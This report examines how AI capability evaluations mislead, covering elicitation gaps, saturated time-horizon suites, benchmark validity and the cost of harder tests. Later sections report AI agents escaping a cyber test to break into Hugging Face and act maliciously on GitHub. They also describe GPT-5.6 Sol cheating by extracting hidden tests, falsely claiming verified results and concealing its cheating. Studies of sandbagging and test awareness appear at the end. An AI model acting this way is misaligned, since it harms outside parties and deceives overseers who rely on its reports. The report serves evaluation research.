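In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but had not completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model that Anthropic had saved later in development. By May this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

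The first of these gains may be partly luck. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the chance of a gap at least this large would be more than one in three. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to explain by chance, because a model with a 30% chance of completing the range would fail ten times in a row less than 3% of the time.

AISI's April result was probably correct for the version of the model AISI tested, which Anthropic soon improved under the same name. The same problem can affect any predeployment evaluation. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in early April 2026, both slightly different from the model that OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

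Older cases show how much better harnesses can raise the scores of existing models. In 2024 Google's Project Naptime gave language models tools that human security researchers use, including a debugger and a code browser, and tested them on a benchmark from Meta. The best score on one set of tasks, exploiting a common type of memory error, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Later that year the nonprofit Palisade Research reported solving 95% of InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking-competition puzzles at about high-school level, using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%. Palisade also used newer models, so some of the 66-point difference, which people often cite as an elicitation gap, came from progress in the models themselves.

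### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cyber Daily quoted OpenAI as saying that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks, a common step in elicitation. It learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

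Published evaluations had already described models that were good at attacking networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reported that the model completed 14 of 15 simulated attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. Irregular found that it could solve 7 of 11 long attack challenges, and in AISI's tests it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, GPT-5.5 researched software vulnerabilities for days and found credible leads in well-protected programs, but never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, below the top level, Critical. A model qualifies as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

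OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI dated the card July 9, during the week that outside investigators later examined and before the company knew about the breach.

The agents then broke into a real company, which no published test had shown. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular had doubted that GPT-5.5's skills would carry over fully to real attacks, partly because it was poor at operational security, which includes avoiding detection. So the published results may well have understated what these agents could do.

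But this is weak evidence of missed capability. Nobody had published an evaluation of the unreleased model, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with its behaviour. The published range scores also came from separate attempts, whereas *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating over several days. Agents working together may succeed at tasks that each would fail alone. And Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, which is consistent with Irregular's doubts.

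The evaluations could miss more about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told, than about capability. A cyber evaluation gives a model a target and records whether it can break in, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would attack a company outside the test. One of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, although the models' hacking skill was already well known.

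Containment was the clearest failure. OpenAI deliberately gave hacking tasks to capable models with weakened refusals, so it had good reason to plan for agents leaving the test environment and to notice quickly if they did. UK AISI also left this risk open, and reported a separate incident in which agents in its own cyber tests carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access and turned off the model developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and it described both choices as common practice in evaluations.

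The break-in therefore counts as a surprise in use, mainly as a failure of containment and secondarily as a failure to test propensity. It is weak evidence that evaluators had badly underestimated the models' hacking skill. It does show a risk of better elicitation, because removing refusals and adding tools makes a test more accurate but also makes an escape more dangerous. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded from the break-in that testing just before release comes too late, since a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

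### Outdated models in academic papers

A simpler problem is that many academic papers test models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, first released in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how common this is. They searched a research index for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and got 112,303 records. They used a language model to pick out the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest of the five fields they chose, ahead of law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

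The study compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

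The size of the gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so for most papers the two researchers assumed that testing took place six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the median stayed above zero under every assumption the researchers tried.

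They also looked for signs of weak elicitation. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported in their full text whether that mode was on. Of the papers that tested a model that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had any. Missing details don't prove that the testing was weak, but they prevent a reader from ruling it out. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Among the papers that the audit could judge on this combination, 8.9% tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak elicitation or didn't report it, and drew a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison.

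*Frontier Lag* does not count underestimates, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any paper's tests with a newer model or a better setup. A newer model might have given the same answer or a worse one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected the audited papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier, but they found no such pattern, which counts against explaining pessimistic papers simply by their use of old models.

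Specialist evaluators mostly avoid this lag because they test new models around the time of release. But anyone who uses the academic literature as an independent check on those evaluators may be reading about models that are a generation old.

### Tests that overstate practical ability

Cases where tests overestimated models are also well documented, including some where the model did not cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program scores the solutions by running tests on them. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 changes that five models had proposed for the benchmark, without telling them who or what had written each one.

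Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated that rate as equivalent to a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rate was on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these only had style problems, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

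Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thought that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults, and it did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. So a benchmark score can overstate how useful an agent is when people first run it, while the same experiment understates what the agent could do with more help. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

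An earlier METR experiment measured usefulness more directly. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve about 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so few people would have guessed from the benchmark that AI would slow these developers down.

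That result no longer describes the current tools. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include a slowdown. METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because many developers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from joining. The people and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, so an experiment that had first suggested benchmarks were too optimistic was now likely to underestimate AI.

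These studies address a different question from the elicitation cases. An attacker needs only one working exploit, however untidy the code, while software developers have to maintain every change they accept. Evidence that benchmarks exaggerate AI's value to developers therefore gives little reassurance about dangerous capabilities. It does apply to dangerous uses that also need sustained, good-quality work, as automated AI research would.

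### How large is the gap?

The amount by which tests underestimate models varies too much for a single correction factor. It is largest in cybersecurity, where raising a low token cap has lengthened time horizons six- or sevenfold. In software and related computer work, gains range from nothing measurable, when METR replaced its own well-tested harnesses, to a near doubling of Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Tests of academic knowledge and mathematics have shown gains of around a fifth. AISI found no gain on health questions and attributes this to a lack of feedback, since a model can run code or try an exploit to see whether it works but cannot check medical advice that way.

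None of the cases above includes a measured gap for biological weapons, one of the dangers that most concern evaluators. This is not reassuring, because SecureBio reported that frequent refusals limited its analysis of GPT-5.5 on one of its biology tests. Those refusals could have hidden some of the model's ability, but nobody published a before-and-after comparison.

The record is selective. A week spent on a harness that leaves a model's score unchanged usually goes unreported, unlike a test that nearly doubles the score, and METR is probably unusual in publishing null results. Researchers also find gaps most easily where a program can check the answer, which helps explain why most of the cases involve code or hacking. The cases are also less independent than they look, because AISI's reports draw on overlapping sets of its own cyber tasks and OpenAI's 59% comes from AISI too.

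These biases probably make the known gaps larger than the typical gap. But the record also leaves out undiscovered underestimates, which may be the most serious. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Even the 100 million tokens AISI allowed on its cyber ranges would be too few to show whether a model can do a week's work.

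## What happens when a model outgrows the tests?

A larger token budget helps only if the test contains tasks hard enough to need it. Once a model passes nearly all of the tasks, the test is saturated. It no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one, and it can't establish an upper limit on what either can do. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its margins of error along with its results.

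### From human times to a time horizon

The S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the observed successes and failures.

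Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the horizon is about 1.6 hours. A model with a "16-hour" horizon would therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours. At 90% the horizon drops to 25 minutes, and at 99% to 27 seconds. This helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

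The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An evaluator also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such tasks are hard to write, so METR has few of them.

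### Why the upper limit disappears

An evaluator can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. If a model solved every task, the fit would keep improving as the horizon h grew, so the data alone could not yield a finite estimate. Strong models still fail some of METR's tasks, but few of the tasks are long enough for an evaluator to locate the limit from those failures.

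In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If we assume for simplicity that all five take a person 20 hours and that b is 0.6, a model with a true horizon of 8.5 hours would solve 1.9 of them on average, and a model with a horizon of 55 hours would solve 3.2. A more than sixfold difference in horizon would therefore change the average result by only 1.3 tasks, a difference that could easily happen by luck.

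The shorter tasks help less than their number suggests, because the evaluator has to extrapolate from them. If a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 11 hours when the slope b is 0.8, 20 hours when b is 0.6, and 32 hours when b is 0.5. To tell these slopes apart, the evaluator has to see how fast success falls on longer tasks, which are in short supply.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from its own data, refitting the curve to each one and seeing how much the estimate changes. If it simply drew 228 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, about one sample in eight would include the five longest tasks no more than twice in total. Those samples would contain very little data to limit how high the estimate could go.

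The upper end of such an interval can even be higher for a weaker model than for a stronger one. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the test suite was nearly saturated and the human times for its longest tasks were more often guesses (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

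A saturated test can still show that a model is at least fairly capable. The suite has 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

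METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published on January 29, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models considerably more precise, but raising the longest time horizon the suite can measure takes longer tasks, not just more tasks of a similar length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. Five weeks after the enlargement, Cotra called the suite nearly saturated. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours followed on May 8, and AISI reported the same problem with its cyber suite that month.

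### METR's evaluations from June to November

In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on only 38 hard tasks, a sensible choice because easy tasks that the model was sure to pass would not have shown its limits. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks, but it failed too rarely for METR to find an upper bound on its abilities.

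METR said that its results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend. This is not very informative, because tests that find no upper bound are also consistent with a model far above the trend. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on what it knew about earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer to give a more confident answer.

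Later that month, cheating kept METR (2026) from getting a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For its September reports on Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, METR used a different set of tasks and asked different questions. For Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. A time horizon can help answer these questions, but even a precise one wouldn't settle either, because the pace of research also depends on how people use the model and what else slows them down. METR said it was not checking whether the model crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

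METR concluded that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those where success can be checked objectively. Comparisons like this avoid much of the saturation problem because METR doesn't need to know how long a task takes a human, only that both models can still improve on it. However, a series of such comparisons can't show how close the latest model is to a dangerous level. Even if each of four models is a substantial step above the one before, an evaluator still needs a fixed reference point to judge how capable the fourth one is.

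### What the replacement tasks can show

The Mythos 5.2 conclusion rested mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a race to train a small language model, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. The race has no maximum score, since a better entrant can always try to train the model faster. It is also a small piece of real AI research, so a strong result is directly relevant to METR's main question.

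It has some weaknesses. Contestants publish their code, so a model may already know many of the tricks. The goal is fixed in advance, so the task doesn't test whether the model can choose a problem worth working on. And relying so much on one task is risky, because a model could be unusually good at speeding up training without being better at research in general.

Sunlight covers some of what the speedrun leaves out. METR describes it as a test of an agent's ability to conduct open-ended research and write a report. A task like this can show whether a model looks for the right evidence and notices when its first idea isn't working. But someone has to judge the report, which takes longer than reading a timer and gives less consistent results. METR would have to read several reports from each model to be sure that a small difference between models was real.

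Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, or LMCA, tests conceptual reasoning using a dataset of arguments that people have rated. It shows that a short task can be difficult. Judging whether an argument works may take a person only a few minutes, but no program can check the answer by running it. Evaluators can reuse the ratings for each new model, which makes the test easy to repeat. The quality of the ratings limits what the test can measure, because a model that judged arguments better than the raters did would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

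None of these tasks produces a number as easy to understand as "16 hours", and METR has not published a way to convert their results into one.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published an update on time horizons by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. Its second task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. On the new measurements, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

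At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. The change from four months to 3.6 is only 10%, too small to suggest much acceleration. The new result matters more because it suggests that rapid growth continues on tasks beyond the old suite's range.

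The longer a task is, the harder it is to find out how long people take to do it. METR normally pays people to do each task, but when it lacks reliable times, it has long used either an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Both are far cheaper than paying several people to finish a project lasting weeks. But an expert's estimate is likely to be less accurate for an unfamiliar project of that length than for an afternoon's work, and a person testing a task may know things about it that a new contractor would not.

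In the update, models were weaker at tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR struggled to find failures like these in its software tasks, so they offer some evidence about what current models can't do. They are less conclusive than a failed program, because a different prompt or group of judges might have changed the outcome.

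The difference plausibly comes from how developers improve models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. METR's original suite uses automatically scored tasks for the same practical reason, so the time horizon has mostly tracked progress in the areas where training works best. Nobody knows how much of that progress carries over to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

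### How much can a time horizon tell us?

Critics have questioned both the human times and what they measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from who gets it right. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

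This is a good reason to distrust the older part of METR's chart, where models passed through that range and probably seemed to improve faster than they did. It is less of a problem for today's models, because the relationship was close to METR's assumption outside that range. But the 228 tasks are not enough to establish whether the assumption still holds at 100 hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside any horizon, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

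*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines errors in the human times. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. Carrying this uncertainty through the whole calculation widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people give up on is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model's 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

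The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

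Hiring people who are new to each task is known to bias the results in the opposite direction, because it makes the human times too long. This bias may well matter more on long tasks, because a newcomer to a large project can spend days learning what the regular team already knows.

A more basic criticism is that the tasks don't resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs inside their own companies. He estimated the horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using METR's measurements directly. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was even larger for the leading models as of September 1. Their extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7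 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

Some of this gap may come from using an 80% success rate. Suppose that 15% of the jobs people give a model are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or a request that makes no sense. With this mixture of jobs, the model from earlier, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, would see its 80% horizon fall from 1.6 hours to 9 minutes, because the impossible jobs account for 15 of the 20 percentage points of failure that an 80% success rate allows. Its 50% horizon would fall only to about 9 hours. If more than 20% of the jobs were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's critics have also raised the question of impossible tasks, but no one can say how much of the gap they explain until the internal figures show how common they are.

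Naam's comparison, like METR's study of code that maintainers would reject, is more relevant to everyday work and automated AI research than to misuse, where one success may be enough to cause harm.

Other evidence supports the view that benchmarks overstate models' abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. Cotra, however, cites agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people would have expected from the models' measured horizons. Those jobs have unusually precise specifications, so both results are consistent with the horizon depending heavily on the type of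 task.

METR agrees with much of the criticism. On its methods page, METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it defends the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons were different, and in its original paper an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

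That defence doesn't fully answer Naam, who also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The other fields METR studied were benchmarks too, so they can't show how fast AI is improving at ordinary work. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have given better models harder work, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the models' ability. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would distinguish slower progress from harder work.

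### What harder tests cost

The price of a human baseline rises with the length of the task. Suppose an evaluator pays experts $100 an hour, has two people do each task, and wants 30 tasks as long as the best model's horizon, about as many as METR had of eight hours or more. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the bill would grow like this:

| Date | Length of each task | Cost of one baseline | Cost of 30 tasks, two baselines each |
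|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 16 hours | $1,600 | $96,000 |
| November 2026 | 51 hours | $5,100 | $305,000 |
| May 2027 | 161 hours (4 working weeks) | $16,100 | $968,000 |
| November 2027 | 512 hours (13 working weeks) | $51,200 | $3.1 million |
| May 2028 | 1,625 hours (41 working weeks) | $163,000 | $9.8 million |

The hourly rate is an assumption, and doubling it would double every cost in the table, but the tenfold yearly growth depends only on the doubling time. For comparison, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost about $100,000. It argues that the basic problem with making new benchmarks is that each generation of models needs a more expensive one.

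The table leaves out several costs. Experts also have to write and test the tasks. Some human baseline attempts will fail, and METR averages only the successful times, so if half the attempts fail, each usable result costs about twice as much. Running the model also gets more expensive, because longer tasks need far more tokens.

Time is a harder constraint than money. A person working 40 hours a week would need about 3.6 months to finish a 620-hour task, and the best model's horizon will reach that length around December 2027 if the trend continues. After that, horizons would double before a person could finish one baseline at that length, no matter how much the evaluator paid. Hiring more people would not speed up an individual baseline much, because METR deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to divide. An evaluator could start baselines early, on tasks well beyond current models, but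 would have to guess which tasks will still be useful a year later.

In cybersecurity, the tasks themselves may be the expensive part of a test. EquiStamp's chief executive estimated that an unpublished software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 30 of them would cost $1.5 million to $3 million before anyone attempted it. The evaluator would also have to replace each flaw once the software maker fixes it and publishes the details, because a model can then learn about it from the web.

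The cheapest way to keep measuring time horizons as models advance is to estimate how long tasks take humans instead of timing them. If those estimates were all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error would equal about four months of progress at the current rate. That is probably acceptable in a forecast of where AI will be in several years, but it is a more serious problem when an evaluator has to decide whether a particular model is too capable to release. Anthropic took less than four months to go from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, and METR considered the newer model a substantial step up.

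## What if a model cheats or holds back during a test?

Evaluators' methods mostly assume that a model tries to do the task as set. A model that cheats gets credit for work it hasn't done, so its score overstates its capability, while a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, gets a score that is too low. Evaluators can't assume the two errors cancel out, because the size of each is unknown.

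Correcting for cheating can also make a score too low. If the evaluator marks a cheating attempt as a failure, the model gets no credit for a task it might have been able to do honestly. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three results from the same runs

METR described some of the ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. On one task, the model used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR had already reported increasingly clear examples of cheating in June 2025, but this time the whole result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

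| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A reasonable evaluator could choose any of the three. Counting cheating as failure fits what most users want, because a program that only fools the checker is useless to them. The problem also occurs outside tests. OpenAI reported that during internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. But counting cheating as failure treats a shortcut as evidence that the model couldn't do the work.

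If evaluators discard the attempts in which a model cheated, they don't have to guess how it would have done without cheating. They also discard runs that crash, but crashes are often unrelated to the task, while cheating can be concentrated on particular tasks. METR found that discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several long tasks, which were among the most informative.

If an evaluator counts a cheating attempt as a success, the model gets credit for the skill of finding a way into a hidden test suite. In cybersecurity, that skill is close to what an evaluator wants to measure. It is a poor substitute for the skills most other work requires, because a real project that takes weeks has no hidden file containing the answer.

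The estimates are so far apart because a few runs on long tasks can decide the result. METR's suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more, so six attempts at each make 30 runs. Suppose all five tasks take a person exactly 16 hours and the curve has the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed in about 13 of the 30 runs, one with a horizon of 71 hours in about 21, and one with a horizon of 270 hours in about 25. Changing the verdict on 12 runs would therefore turn the lowest estimate into the highest. METR's actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but they do little to limit how high the horizon estimate can go.

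Each confidence interval assumes one way of counting, so the intervals do not reflect this disagreement. Even so, the interval for the discarded version extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are a minimum and a maximum only if the reviewers caught all the cheating. In that case, the result without cheating would lie between them, since an honest attempt in place of each cheating one would have either succeeded or failed. Any cheating the reviewers missed would make even 11.3 hours too high. The upper figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite.

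Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. That would be surprising for OpenAI's newest and most capable model, so the standard method was probably too harsh in this case, though the comparison doesn't show by how much.

METR fell back on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. That conclusion is plausible, but neither piece of evidence solves the original problem. The model may have cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks too, and METR did not report how anyone had checked for this. Using the trend assumes that the model is not an exception, which is one of the things an evaluation is meant to test.

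GPT-5.4 had caused a milder version of the same problem a few months earlier. OpenAI notes that its horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. That is roughly a factor of two, compared with 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both GPT-5.4 figures were within the range that METR's suite can measure, and under the same simplified assumptions as before, the difference between them is only about three of the 30 longest runs. METR could therefore correct the estimate and still have a usable one.

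### Reducing the damage from cheating

The rate of cheating depends on the test as well as the model. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can both affect it. UK AISI's cyber tests gave different results from METR's software tasks. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of AISI's samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. An evaluator therefore can't use the cheating rate from one set of tasks to correct the score on another.

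A better solution is for the evaluator to close the loophole, state the rule more clearly and repeat every attempt at the task. Repeating only the attempts in which the model cheated would give it extra chances. But repairs take time, and the model may still find another loophole.

Reviewers also need to see more than the finished work. To see how GPT-5.6 Sol would respond to pressure to cheat, AISI gave it machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning trace, the record of its intermediate reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out of its message to the user. Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who relied on the models' own summaries would have recorded some of these failures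 as successes.

### When a model recognises a test

Reading the reasoning can also reveal evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A capability score can still be accurate in this case, since a model may recognise a programming test and still write the best program it can. Awareness is more of a problem when the evaluator is checking for misbehaviour such as sandbagging, because the model may behave well only when it recognises the check. A reassuring result is then weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real situation.

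Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 was holding back by comparing its results when high scores might block its release with its results when it had no such incentive to do badly. The evaluator doesn't have to know the model's true ability to use this method. If accuracy falls when the incentive is present, the model is probably holding back.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly on one test that gave it an incentive to score below 50%, and every question on two simpler tests. It was the first OpenAI model that had not sandbagged on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. But on the first test, 52% of samples with the incentive showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. In some reasoning traces, the model identified the test as a sandbagging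 or deception evaluation.

The model probably recognized the test because of the incentive. This is hard to avoid because the model needs a reason to underperform, and an obvious reason can make the situation look staged.

The other 48% of samples are more reassuring. Even if every wrong answer came from this group, the model would have answered more than 99% of the group's questions correctly. Test awareness could therefore explain most of the good result only if the model had also recognised the test in these samples without saying so.

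Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less aware that it was being tested, or its awareness may have been less visible. Its accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In about 70% of samples from one sandbagging test, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose. A wrong guess doesn't make the test reliable, because the model may still be acting on what it thinks the evaluator wants.

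In OpenAI's own measurements, however, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in "metagaming" slightly more often than GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Metagaming is when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This is a broader category than evaluation awareness, so the two measurements do not contradict each other, but together they give little reason to think that models are becoming less aware of tests. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned more often than its predecessors that it was being tested, and in May 2026 Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark did so at the highest rate it had yet observed.

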